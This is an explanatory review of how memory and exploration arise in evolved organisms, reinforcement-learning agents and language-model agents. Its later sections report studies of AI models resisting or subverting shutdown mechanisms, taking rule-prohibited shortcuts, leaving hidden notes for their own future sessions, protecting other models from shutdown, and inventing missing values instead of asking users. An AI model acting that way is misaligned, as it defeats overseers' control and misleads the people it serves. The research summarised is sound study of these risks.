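The 2013 study examines an organism from one of 50 populations that evolved on four simple paths, two with only right turns and two with only left turns. An organism can't sense the end of a path without stepping off it, so the researchers thought the best strategy was to take one step too many and stop. This organism did that on left-turn paths. On right-turn paths, it counted its steps and turned back at the end without leaving the path. The researchers had not selected for counting, and the other populations evolved other strategies.

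The organism's count was a form of memory, because it depended on what the organism had done so far in its life. But the number at which it turned back was part of its inherited program, which selection had fitted to the paths its ancestors encountered. When Grabowski and colleagues lengthened a right-turn path, the organism turned back before the end. On an unfamiliar left-turn path, it went the wrong way at the first turn and failed to reproduce. Its ancestors had encountered only four paths, so a rule that worked on just those four had served them as well as a general one.

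### How much an evolved network stores

The signs on Grabowski's paths determine how much an organism has to remember. In tasks where this amount is less clear, researchers need a way to measure it. In *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012) developed such a measure for agents that catch or avoid falling blocks.

Each agent moves along the bottom row of a 20-by-20 grid whose left and right edges join. Blocks fall diagonally, one at a time, and the agent has to catch those that are two cells wide and avoid those that are four cells wide. It has four upward-facing sensors with a gap in the middle, and only three of the eight readings they can produce reveal the block's width. The agent also has to compare at least two readings to tell which way the block is drifting. Marstaller and colleagues report that an agent can't master the task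 without memory.

Their measure, R, is the information an agent's internal state contains about its environment beyond what its sensors currently show. If E is the state of the environment, S the sensor readings and M the internal state, then:

R = H(E | S) − H(E | S, M)

The first term is the uncertainty about the environment that remains once we know the sensor readings. The second is the uncertainty that remains once we also know the internal state. In the corridor with a reliable sign, R is zero while the agent is looking at the sign, because its sensors show where the prize is. At the doors, R is one bit if the agent remembers the sign and zero if it has forgotten. R would also be zero if the agent had drawn a chalk line to the correct door, because R measures only memory inside the agent.

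To calculate R, the researchers described the environment with four yes-or-no facts: whether any sensor detected the block, which side of the agent it was on, whether it was wide, and which way it was drifting. They chose these facts by judgement, so R would not measure anything else the agents stored.

They evolved two kinds of network, each with four sensor nodes, ten internal nodes and two motor nodes. One kind consisted of logic gates, while the other used the weighted sums of an ordinary neural network. In each of 200 runs per kind, a population of 100 networks evolved for 10,000 generations. Every network faced all 80 combinations of block width, direction and starting position. Only its number of correct catches and avoidances, not R, affected how many copies it left.

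On average, R nevertheless rose with fitness in both kinds of network. The logic-gate networks reached higher R and did better at the task. Eighteen of their 200 runs produced a perfect network, whereas the best of the ordinary neural networks got 77 of the 80 blocks right. The networks inherited the ability to store information, not the information itself, and each built up its information about a block while the block was falling. Their internal states contained more information about the situation two steps earlier than about the present one, which fits the need to compare readings to find the block's direction.

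Marstaller and colleagues also compared the final networks across runs, because R and fitness can rise over the same generations without one depending on the other. R was correlated with fitness among the logic-gate networks (0.55) but not among the ordinary networks (−0.10). The researchers suspect that ordinary networks have more difficulty storing information. But they also rounded each internal value of these networks to 0 or 1 before calculating R, and rounding can only lose information. They argue that this doesn't bias the measure, though their argument is exact only for very fine rounding.

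As the logic-gate networks evolved, an agent's sensor readings predicted its next movement increasingly well at first and then less well, so the agents' movements came to depend more on their internal states. This is better evidence that the networks used what they stored than a correlation, which doesn't show such use.

### A maze with swapped controls

Yamin and colleagues built a maze called ForkWorld to illustrate their theorem that a successful agent must remember any difference between environments that calls for incompatible actions. A short corridor leads to a fork with one arm going up and one going down, each three cells long. The agent can see its position and which end it has to reach. In half the episodes, the simulation secretly swaps the "up" and "down" controls. The agent gets 1 for reaching the correct end and nothing for reaching the wrong end or running out of its 50 steps.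 It also loses 0.01 with every step.

When the agent first arrives at the fork, it can't know which control will take it up, but it can find out by pressing one. A wrong step lowers its discounted payoff by only about 0.04 if it turns back at once, so trying a control is well worth it. But the agent has to remember the result. An agent without memory that always takes the action it rates highest will press the same control again when it returns, because it sees the same fork.

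In the tests, every agent always took the action it rated highest. A memoryless agent could therefore succeed at most half the time, as in the corridor, and it could reach that rate by always using the same control for a given goal.

Yamin and colleagues compared six types of agent. Three used recurrent networks, which pass an internal state from each step to the next and so can store information throughout an episode. The researchers trained each type eight times from different random starting points, for 5,000 episodes each time.

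| Agent | Information available to it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | Present observation | 0.19 |
| Short window | Last three observations and last two actions | 0.88 |
| Recurrent | Observations so far | 0.75 |
| Recurrent with actions | Observations and actions so far | 0.78 |
| Memoryless, told the answer | Present observation and whether the controls are swapped | 1.00 |
| Recurrent, told the answer | Observations and actions so far, and whether the controls are swapped | 0.78 |

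They then trained a simple classifier to tell from an agent's internal state at the fork whether the controls were swapped. At the first arrival, the classifier was right 48 per cent of the time for all four types of agent that had not been told the answer, which is no better than chance. After an agent had entered an arm and come back, the classifier was right 97 per cent of the time for the short-window agents and the recurrent agents that saw only observations, 100 per cent for recurrent agents that also saw their actions, and half the time for memoryless agents. The trial step therefore put the information into memory.

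The near-perfect scores are only limited evidence of the memory's quality. Neither the maze nor the agents' choices in these tests involved any randomness, so repeated runs under the same conditions were identical. The classifier only had to separate a few memory states, which it could do if they differed at all. In a more demanding test, the researchers trained another network to predict the agent's next position from its internal state and its action. For the recurrent agents that saw only observations, a predictor that ignored memory was wrong 46 per cent of the time at the fork, while one that used their internal states was wrong 17 per cent of the time. Using internal states did not improve the predictions for the memoryless agents.

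The success rates also reflect how hard the agents were to train. An agent without memory could score at most 0.5, by always using the same control for each goal, but the memoryless agents scored 0.19. Yamin and colleagues explain that the same view of the fork required opposite actions in different episodes, so training kept pushing the network in opposite directions and it never settled on a choice. Many agents hesitated at the fork or went back down the corridor until time ran out.

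The recurrent agents had a similar problem. Their success rate stayed at 0.78 when they were told whether the controls were swapped, although a memoryless network given the same information succeeded every time. Their failures were therefore not due to a lack of information about the controls. The short-window agents did better with a much smaller memory, probably because the last three observations and two actions contain the result of a trial step in an easily used form.

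No agent in ForkWorld strictly meets the conditions of the theorem, because none can come close enough to the payoff of an agent that knew the controls from the start. The maze therefore illustrates the idea behind the theorem more than it tests it.

### Maps in the memory of blind agents

Finding the way through a house takes much more memory than the one bit an agent needs in ForkWorld. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to cross simulated copies of real houses without sight, hearing or touch. An agent knew only its goal's coordinates and its own position and heading. It received reward for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it, but not for making a map, and nothing in its recurrent network was designed to hold one.

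The agents reached 95 per cent of their goals in houses they had never encountered. They found obstacles by bumping into them and spent most of their time following walls. On a scale where 100 means always arriving by the shortest route, they scored 63. A hand-written program that headed for the goal and followed any wall in its way scored 46, even though it was always given the better direction around the wall.

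The trained agents almost never succeeded when Wijmans and colleagues let them use only the present observation. Their performance improved as they could remember more steps, up to 1,000, in which they travelled about 89 metres. This test exaggerates how much memory the task requires, because the agents had learned to rely on memory during training. But agents trained from the start with a memory limit of 256 steps also did worse than agents with no limit, so long memories do seem to help with the task.

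To find out what the agents stored, the researchers copied an agent's final memory into a second agent trained to start with one. The second agent made the same journey in the same house and scored 85, about as well as the best agents that could see. It took shortcuts where the first agent had wandered. Some of this improvement came from training the second agent, since second agents that started with an empty memory scored about 72. Those that started with the memory of an untrained network that had been moved along the same route did no better than those with an empty memory. The copied memory was equally useful for the journey back, so it was more than a list of the moves that led to the goal.

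The researchers could also reconstruct rough floor plans from the memories. The plans overlapped with the real ones by 32.5 per cent on average, compared with 12.5 per cent when the memory came from an untrained network. Some of the plans from trained agents included areas that the agent had never entered. For example, when an agent had followed one wall, the plan often showed a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. Part of that prediction must have come from what the reconstructing network had learned about houses in general.

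The agents' memories were less accurate about detours that had led nowhere than about the rest of the route. This may be why the second agents took shortcuts, since the detours had largely disappeared from the memory they inherited.

Wijmans and colleagues suggest that mapping may be a natural solution to the problem of navigation, much as eyes have evolved separately in different animal lineages. Their agents all used the same kind of network and training method, so this is weaker evidence of convergence than eyes in unrelated animals. The agents' solutions also varied with the conditions. An agent trained in a single house with fixed coordinates memorised the shortest routes and succeeded every time there, but never in a new house. Agents with a depth camera navigated well, yet the researchers found no convincing evidence of floor plans in their memories. They suspect that sight allowed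 simpler solutions.

### Exploration learned from reward alone

The blind agents had to explore each house to cross it, but training never rewarded them for finding anything out. Designers of learning systems often encourage exploration directly, by making the agent sometimes act at random or giving it a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. An agent may not need this encouragement if it trains on many different tasks and can remember what happened earlier in each one.

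Two 2016 papers, one by Yan Duan and colleagues and one by Jane Wang and colleagues, developed this approach in a method now known as RL². As *First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) describes it, a recurrent network attempts the same task several times in a row, keeping its memory from one attempt to the next, and then receives a new task. Training adjusts the network's weights to increase its total reward over the series of attempts. An agent that uses the early attempts to learn about the task can earn more in the later ones, so training can favour exploration as a means to reward.

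Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested which conditions this requires. They proposed that the same task must recur, the agent must be able to remember earlier attempts, and training must give weight to rewards in later attempts. They removed these conditions one at a time in two environments. In the first, the agent repeatedly chose among three slot machines with different chances of paying out. In the second, it had to cross a frozen lake to reach a goal without falling into a hole, and received more reward the sooner it arrived.

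Their agent was a language model with three billion parameters, retrained to estimate the value of each action from a record of its past actions, observations and rewards. They varied how much of this record the model received, measured in tokens, the small units into which it divides its input. In the table, 0 is the average score for random actions and 1 is the score of an agent given the best actions in advance.

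| Conditions | Slot machines | Frozen lake |
|---|---|---|
| Task lasts 30 attempts on average, 1,024 tokens | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Task lasts 10 attempts on average | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Task lasts 3 attempts on average | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| New task at every attempt | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| 30 attempts, 256 tokens | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| 30 attempts, 64 tokens | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 30 attempts, 32 tokens | −0.05 | not reported |
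| 30 attempts, no weight on later attempts | about the same | 0.41 |

With all three conditions in place, the agent beat two standard methods for choosing among slot machines. On the lake, it visited many different cells in its early attempts and later concentrated on routes to the goal it had found. In some trials, though, it never found the goal, and in others it found a goal early by luck and stopped exploring.

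The results for recurrence and memory agree with the earlier calculation for a safe and an unknown option, in which trying the unknown option was worthwhile only if the agent could use the result in a later round. But some of the drop in score was unavoidable, because no strategy can do better than chance if the slot machines change after every pull. Rentschler and Roberts also measured exploration mainly through reward, so an agent that explored and then forgot what it had found would have scored as badly as one that never explored. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that recurrence and memory make exploration worthwhile than that exploration disappears without them.

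The third condition turned out to be unnecessary with the slot machines. The agent still tried different machines when training gave no weight to later attempts, so training could not have favored learning about a machine as a means to later reward. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the network's estimates vary in a way that resembles Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one plausible chance of winning for each machine from its current beliefs and plays the machine with the highest draw. An unfamiliar machine sometimes gets a high draw, so the agent tries it. The network's choices were varied at first and became more predictable with experience, which is some evidence for this explanation, but Rentschler and Roberts haven't established the mechanism.

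Some exploration would occur even without random variation. Suppose every chance of winning from 0 to 1 is equally likely. An untried machine then has an expected chance of one half, and a machine that has lost its only trial has an expected chance of one third. An agent that cares only about the next pull will therefore move on to an untried machine. Its behaviour can look like a search for information, but it gathers information only as a by-product, and it may settle on a mediocre machine that happens to win early.

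On the lake, removing the weight on later attempts lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.41. Finding a distant goal takes a sequence of steps, and exploration that arose only as a by-product of seeking immediate reward was less effective there.

The researchers had generated all the training data in advance with random actions, so exploration did not come entirely from seeking reward, and the network could learn what exploration was worth without first having to explore. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) presents a more recent method that builds the opportunity to use what an agent learns into the training objective. It starts from the observation that an agent with only one try should take the action it currently believes is best, while an agent that can try again has a reason to vary its actions. Training for reward this way, with no exploration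 bonus, kept the agent's choices more varied than a standard method that rewards variety. In Craftax, a larger and more open-ended simulated world, the new method performed about as well as a carefully tuned version of the standard one.

### When training discourages exploration

An agent that generates its own training data may never learn to explore, even when it needs to explore to get a high score. The small transformers that failed to step back and read the sign had this problem because their reward came so much later. Norman and Clune identify a different obstacle. When exploration lowers reward at first and the agent hasn't yet learned to use what it finds, training teaches it not to explore.

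One of their environments is a dark room with rewards hidden at several locations. The agent can see only its own coordinates and has ten attempts in the same room. Each location's reward is drawn uniformly from −4 to 2. An unknown location is therefore worth −1 on average, but one in three is positive, and those average 1.

Visiting one unknown location on the first attempt lowers the agent's expected total reward by 1. If the location is good, the agent can return to it on each of the nine remaining attempts, which adds 9 × ⅓ × 1 = 3 to the expected total. The table gives the expected change in total reward for an agent with or without each of the two skills, assuming it never returns to a bad location.

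| | Does not return to good locations | Always returns to good locations |
|---|---|---|
| Does not explore | 0 | 0 |
| Explores | −1 | 2 |

The agent needs both skills, exploring and returning to good locations, to gain anything. At the start of training it has neither, because its weights are random. Exploring then usually loses reward, so training makes it less likely. Without exploring, the agent finds no good locations, so it never learns to return to them. If it returned to a good location on a fraction r of its later attempts, exploring would change its expected total reward by 3r − 1, which is positive only when r exceeds one third.

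RL² did fail in this way. Its agents hardly moved and earned almost nothing. When Norman and Clune changed the rewards to range from 0 to 2, so that visiting an unknown location was immediately worthwhile, the RL² agents moved about consistently and did reasonably well.

They found the same pattern with slot machines. One machine always paid 0.5, and the others paid 0 on average, although the best of them usually paid much more than 0.5. Each agent had 100 pulls. Four of five RL² training runs produced agents that played the safe machine every time, earning exactly 50. Thompson sampling, which explores by a fixed rule instead of a learned one, averaged 123. When the safe machine paid nothing, RL² learned to explore well, although that version offered strictly less reward. In a more complex maze, where 70% of the reward locations gave −1 and the rest gave +1, every RL² agent learned to spin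 on the spot. Longer training did not solve the problem.

Natural selection could face the same obstacle. A mutation that makes an animal explore will tend to disappear if the animal can't use what it finds, and a mutation that helps it use what it finds gives no advantage if it never explores. But animals often come across information while doing something else, as Mery and Kawecki's flies did with the quinine. Selection can then improve memory first, and exploration may become worthwhile afterwards.

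An exploration bonus does not necessarily solve the problem. Norman and Clune also tested HyperX, which rewards visits to unfamiliar situations early in training and gradually withdraws that reward. In the dark room, its agents moved more than the RL² agents, but the ordinary reward still discouraged them from exploring, so they mostly revisited places they already knew. They earned slightly less than the RL² agents.

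Another solution is to train the two skills separately. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2020) describes the difficulty as a chicken-and-egg problem and illustrates it with a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen. The robot cannot learn which searches are useful until it can cook with what it finds, and it cannot learn to cook until it finds the ingredients. The method gives the robot a label for each training kitchen, so it can memorise where the ingredients are in each one and learn to cook before it has learned to search.

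Norman and Clune's own method, First-Explore, trains two policies and doesn't need such labels. The first policy learns to earn as much reward as possible in a single attempt, using the record of earlier exploration. The second learns to explore, and the method judges each exploratory attempt by whether the first policy does better afterwards, so losing reward while exploring doesn't count against the second policy. After training, the researchers choose how many attempts the agent spends exploring before it switches to earning reward.

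On the slot machines, First-Explore averaged 128, compared with 56 for RL². In the dark room, it earned ten times as much reward as RL², and in the maze it averaged 0.47, where no agent could average more than 0.64. These results show that the networks could learn to explore and to remember what they found. RL² failed because of how its training rewarded exploration, even though its objective was total reward, as the researchers wanted.

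First-Explore scores each exploratory attempt only by the result of the next attempt to earn reward, so it doesn't learn to gather information that would become useful only after further exploration. It can also be dangerous outside a simulation because its exploring policy has not learned to avoid penalties. Norman and Clune give the example of a robot chef that, when trying a new recipe, might damage the kitchen or injure someone to gain information.

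## Information gathering and memory in language-model agents

The agents that Norman and Clune trained started with random weights, so they learned all their information-gathering behavior from reward. A language model, by contrast, has already learned to predict an enormous amount of human text before its developers train it on any task, including laboratory notebooks, detective stories and programmers' to-do lists. It becomes an agent when a program called a harness carries out the commands it writes and gives it the results as text.

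The text such an agent can read at once, called its context, is limited in length. In a long job, the harness has to drop or shorten earlier material. Like the agent at the two doors, the agent may then face a decision that depends on something it can no longer read.

An agent booking a trip might write down that the customer has to arrive by six o'clock and reread the note an hour later. It may do this because training rewarded successful bookings and runs with such notes succeeded more often, because it is imitating people who wrote similar notes in its training text, or because the developers gave it a notes file and told it to use the file. Only training on reward selects for an outcome. Learning to predict text favours whatever people wrote, so it would preserve useless note-taking habits as faithfully as useful ones. Many agents combine all three influences, and researchers have to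 change one at a time to separate them.

### Learning what to keep from the final answer

Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *MEM1*, trained a model with seven billion parameters to answer several questions in one session by searching Wikipedia. A session goes as follows:

1. The agent writes a short passage, called its internal state, with what it knows so far and what it plans to do. It then writes a search query.
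2. The harness returns the search results.
3. The agent writes a new internal state based on the old one and the results, followed by another query or its final answers.
4. The harness deletes the old state, the old query and the old results.

If the agent leaves something out of its new state, it has to search again to get it back. Training rewarded the agent only for final answers that exactly matched the reference answers, not for keeping good or short notes.

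The training algorithm makes the words in a run more likely if the run received more reward than expected, and less likely if it received less. This applies to the internal states as well as the answers, so notes that lead to correct answers become more common. Because the harness deletes text during a run, Zhou and colleagues had to calculate the probability of each word using only the text the agent could read when it wrote that word. Otherwise, training would have treated the agent as if it still had the deleted information.

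They trained the agent on pairs of questions and tested it on up to 16 questions at a time. The table gives the average number of exactly correct answers and the most text each agent had in its context at any point in the 16-question sessions.

| Agent | 2 questions | 8 questions | 16 questions | Peak context (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEM1, 7 billion parameters | 0.71 | 1.87 | 1.97 | 1,040 |
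| Same prompt and deletions without this training, 7 billion | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 1,330 |
| Keeps its whole history, 7 billion | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 4,330 |
| Keeps its whole history, 14 billion | 0.73 | 1.55 | 0.57 | 3,840 |

When given 16 questions, the trained agent got three and a half times as many right as a model twice its size. But that was still only about two, hardly more than it got right when given eight. The harness allowed at most 20 turns, little more than one search per question, so the agent may have run out of searches as well as forgetting what it found.

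The second row of the table separates the effect of reward from that of the developers' tools. With only the prompt and the deletions, the model averaged 0.26 correct answers out of two, and training on reward raised this to 0.71. Some of this gain must have come from better searching and answering, which the reward also encouraged. Zhou and colleagues also trained a version to imitate sessions by a stronger model, GPT-4o, in the same format. On single questions, this version was right 30 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for the agent trained on reward and 29 per cent for the model with only the prompt and the deletions.

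A single reward at the end of a task is a crude signal of how well an agent used its memory. If the agent correctly records a date it needs and then makes a mistake in its last search, training discourages both. *Memory-R2* (2026) identifies a related problem in two earlier systems, Memory-R1 and Mem-α, which have to learn what to store over many sessions mainly from the final outcome. *MemPO* (2026) instead adds a reward for keeping only relevant information in memory. This may make learning easier, but because the agent is rewarded directly for managing its memory, it can't be evidence that selection for results alone produces memory.

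### Notes in ordinary files

Zhou and colleagues' harness required the agent to rewrite its notes at every turn. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, gave the agent more choice about its notes. Their agent could create, search and edit files with the same commands that programmers use. Its jobs were making a series of dependent purchases, repairing software, answering research questions and developing machine-learning models. Whenever the harness cleared the context, the agent had to write one summary file, but any other notes were optional. The reward depended only on the job.

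A four-billion-parameter model with the same file system completed 17.4 per cent of the test tasks before this training and 54.4 per cent after it. It improved most on the shopping tasks, from 11.6 to 97.1 per cent. The harness cleared the transcript between purchases, so the agent had to preserve the customer's requirements and its own earlier choices.

Luo and colleagues tested whether the agent was using what it had saved. Its success rate fell by 14.1 percentage points when they blanked its files the first time the context was cleared, and by 11.5 points when they replaced the contents with notes from a different task. In another version, training reinforced everything except the responses that wrote or read memory files, and the agent completed only 21.1 per cent of tasks. So most of the improvement depended on learning to use the files, even though nobody had rewarded good notes.

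Much of the agent's success came from the mandatory summary. An agent trained with that file alone completed 41.8 per cent of tasks. Optional notes became more common during training, but the agent voluntarily stored something, retrieved it and used it in only 20.9 per cent of episodes in the last quarter, up from 8.0 per cent in the first.

Imitation also affected what the agent could learn. Luo and colleagues trained a comparison agent that had six special memory commands instead of files. It tried them in only 53 of 261,941 responses and never stored a piece of information, retrieved it and used it. Even before this training, the model assigned much higher probabilities to file commands than to the special ones, probably because file commands are common in the code it had learned from. Reward can only reinforce what an agent tries, so selection acted on variation that came from human text.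 Fly breeders face the same limit when their population lacks suitable genetic variation.

### Asking, searching and guessing

The agents in these experiments couldn't have answered most of the questions without searching. It is harder to tell whether an agent will notice that it lacks a fact and look it up.

In 2024, Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 simple slot-machine problems, and the models usually didn't explore enough. Only GPT-4 did well, and only when it received a summary of its past results and a prompt to reason step by step. Those models are now several generations old, and nobody had trained them for such problems. The small language model that Rentschler and Roberts trained did learn to explore slot machines well, so the 2024 result doesn't show what language models in general can do.

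More recent tests often concern facts that only the user knows. Asking takes the user's time, so an agent shouldn't always ask. Suppose an agent has to write a report in one of two formats, a wrong guess would waste 30 minutes of the user's time, and answering a question would take 2 minutes. If the agent can guess correctly 80 per cent of the time, guessing wastes 6 minutes on average, so it should ask. At 95 per cent, guessing wastes only 1.5 minutes on average, so it should guess.

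Models differ greatly in how often they ask users for missing information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models office tasks with important details missing and a tool for asking the user. In 100 sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came on average about halfway through the work, when they might already have based much of it on a guess. Some of the missing details didn't affect the result, so even a perfect agent wouldn't have asked in every session.

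Newer models still rarely ask users questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who often left some requirements unstated. On tasks where the user wanted information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 per cent. No other model asked in more than 5 per cent. Of 609 questions from all the models, 53 per cent were about something the user had already stated and only 24 per cent were about something the user had left out.

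Agents often failed to meet a missing requirement even after asking about it. On the information tasks, they met it in 10 of 33 cases (30 per cent), compared with 61 per cent when they worked from the original request. But agents asked more often on harder tasks, and the simulated users limited what agents could learn by asking, so these figures don't show that asking was unhelpful.

In earlier tests summarised by *AgentAbstain* (2026), agents that had to use software tools without all the necessary details tended to invent the missing values instead of asking for them. In another of those tests, all ten language models asked too rarely, and the problem got worse as conversations went on.

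An agent sometimes recognises that it lacks information and acts anyway. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with a meaningless placeholder and let the model choose between acting and asking what the task was. In some responses, the model stated that the task description was missing and then took an action instead of asking.

Training may be partly responsible. If developers train an agent on fully specified tasks with nobody to ask, asking questions can never improve its score. But reward can also encourage asking. *AgentAbstain* mentions the AskBench project, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to ask and when to answer.

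Instructions also have a large effect. On *PersonaCUABench* tasks that required an action, agents asked a question 78 per cent of the time when the user had asked to review first, and 16 per cent of the time when the user had told them to act. Most of the questions in the first group asked for confirmation, so they are better evidence that agents follow instructions than that they are curious. The harness also matters. *AM-Bench* (2026) paired each model with several harnesses on 48 tasks with different amounts of information missing, and found that the same change of harness could improve one model's success rate and lower another's. A score for asking or guessing therefore measures the combination of model and harness.

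### Tests for instrumental goals

Most tests based on the instrumental convergence thesis concern self-preservation, resources and deception, with information and memory playing only a small part. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (Yufei He and colleagues, 2025), the best-known early example, tests whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 written scenarios in six categories, such as avoiding shutdown, self-replication and hiding unwanted behaviour. The tested model writes what it would do, and a second model judges whether the response shows the behaviour.

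Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used these scenarios to follow OLMo-3, whose developers have released copies from many stages of its training. The seven-billion-parameter version showed instrumental behaviour in 25.0 per cent of scenarios after learning from example answers, and in 38.2 per cent after training on people's or models' preferences between answers. The rate peaked at 46.1 per cent early in reinforcement learning, where rewards depended on answers that a program could check, and then fell to 11.8 per cent by the end.

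The rate did not keep rising, which suggests that training on reward does not always strengthen instrumental goals. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that checking a mathematical answer gives a model little reason to acquire resources or avoid shutdown. The overall fall seems real, since 13 scenarios changed from showing the behaviour to not showing it, and only three changed the other way. The height of the peak is less certain, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of the responses at that stage. The researchers also cut off every response at 1,024 tokens, so if the model's reasoning grew longer during training, the judges may have seen less of its plan.

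The wording of the prompt can matter more than the training. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) added one of two short endings to each of the same scenarios. One told the model to put completing its objective first and preserve its ability to act, while the other told it to be transparent and accept being overridden. For one 30-billion-parameter model, the rate was 81.7 per cent with the first ending and 2.8 per cent with the second, so a model's score on this benchmark depends on the prompt as well as the model.

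A model's behaviour in a task may also differ from what it writes about a scenario. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven kinds of office and computing work. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which the rules usually prohibited. The researchers scored the changes each agent made on the computer. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut.

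In one of the seven tasks, which is about memory, the agent handles customer-support requests and can pass information to the next shift through an approved queue. The agent can take a shortcut by leaving hidden notes for its own future sessions. This would be a clear sign of memory as an instrumental goal, but it was rare. This task and three others together produced only 13 of the 86 cases, in 960 runs.

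*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) treats gathering unnecessary information as one of the warning signs of power-seeking. Seven models maintained a simulated computer system, and automated judges looked for this and other actions beyond what each task required. After using human labels to correct the judges' errors, Azarm and colleagues estimated rates of power-seeking from 0 to about 5 per cent, depending on the model. They acknowledge that it can be unclear what a task requires. An administrator who checks a log that turns out to be irrelevant may just be careful, since nobody can know beforehand which log contains the fault.

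### Goals, instructions and imitation

Researchers disagree about what such behaviour means when it occurs, most sharply over shutdown. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, report more than 100,000 trials in which a shutdown mechanism might interrupt models before they finished a simple task. Some models subverted the mechanism, in up to 97 per cent of trials, even when instructed not to interfere with it.

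Others see this as a misreading of instructions. The models had received conflicting orders, to complete the task and to allow shutdown, and had to guess which took priority. In a follow-up experiment with three models, the resistance disappeared once the instructions stated that allowing shutdown was more important than finishing the task. Schlatter and colleagues also found that the clarity of the instruction affected behaviour, but clearer wording did not always remove the resistance in their trials.

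These explanations can be compatible. If a model avoids shutdown only because shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task, then staying on is an instrumental goal. The success of clearer instructions is evidence against survival as a final goal, but it doesn't rule out survival as an instrumental one, since an agent with new priorities should also choose different means. It also makes the behaviour less worrying, because developers could prevent it by stating their priorities, at least in situations they have foreseen.

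A third explanation is that models imitate what they have read, which includes many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. Extra documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the share of misaligned responses from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these effects but did not eliminate them. According to The Next Web (2026), researchers at Anthropic traced harmful behaviour by their model Claude in one test to internet text that depicts AI as evil and intent on preserving itself.

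Imitation could also explain behaviour that serves no obvious purpose for the model. Fortune (2026) describes experiments in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. The University of California researchers who ran the experiments suggest that the models may have learned this from human text, in which people often protect one another.

Imitation and instrumental reasoning can produce the same action, so how often agents take it can't by itself distinguish the two. Changing whether the action would help is more informative. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did this in two versions of their tasks in which the rules allowed the shortcut. Agents took it in 17 of 210 runs when it was useful for the task and in only one when it was useless. When the shortcut was prohibited, closing off the official procedure raised the number of runs in which agents took it from 4 to 37 of 210.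 Telling agents that the task was critically important made no difference.

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, found that the usefulness of a prohibited action had a weaker effect on whether models took it. In more than 600,000 trials with 23 models, they varied 12 features of simulated workplaces. Six were strategic, such as a threat to replace the model or whether a prohibited action would achieve its purpose. The other six included general instructions, irrelevant text and the date. The two groups predicted prohibited behaviour about equally well, but whether the action would work had only a small effect. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models were not strongly driven by consequences. They also note that they had often made the action's effectiveness harder to notice than the threats, and that they don't know what the models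 believed about it. In Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' tasks, an agent could discover for itself that the official procedure had failed, which may explain the larger effect there.

The same method could test whether an agent seeks information as a means. Suppose an agent can read a file before choosing between two actions, and can tell from the description whether the contents could affect which action is better. If it wants information only as a means, it should read the file much more often when the contents could matter. An agent that read it equally often in both cases might be following a habit from its training or from human text, or it might want the information for its own sake.

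## When seeking information becomes an end in itself

An agent that wants information for its own sake will sometimes spend time and energy finding out things it can never use. The desire can still persist under selection if acting on it usually leads to good results. Information could be like food, which a hungry animal wants for its own sake, although selection favored hunger because eating helps animals survive and reproduce.

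### Wanting what one cannot work out

In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) ask why people want things like food and sex when only successful descendants count in selection. In their model, an agent that understood the world perfectly would do best if it wanted only descendants. Real animals lack that understanding, and selection can't easily supply it. A few mutations can make an animal like carrots a little more, but giving it knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would be far harder. The animal also couldn't learn about those effects quickly enough by trial and error.

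How knowledge leads to offspring can be just as hard to trace. A young animal that explores a valley may not need what it learned until years later, during a drought it could not have foreseen.

Samuelson and Swinkels calculate how strong a built-in desire should be. Their examples concern eating and sex, but the calculation also works for looking at a sign. Suppose an animal estimates that looking will change its chance of survival by t percentage points, while the true average change is 5 + 0.5t. When it estimates a loss of 4 points, looking would raise its chance of survival by 3 points on average, but an animal that cared only about survival would refuse to look. The animal does best if it also values looking for its own sake, as much as a 10-point gain in its chance of survival. It then looks whenever t is above −10, which is when looking helps on average.

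If the animal's estimates were correct, the best value for this extra desire would be zero. If the estimates were less informative, so that the true change was 5 + 0.1t, the best value would be 50 points, and the animal would look almost regardless of what it believed. Samuelson and Swinkels think this is why people can't stop themselves from blinking for more than a few seconds.

The strength of the desire therefore depends on how badly the agent misjudges an action in close cases, not on how important the action is. For example, an agent that understood what maps are for would not need a separate desire to read them, however useful they were.

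### Searching for the best reward

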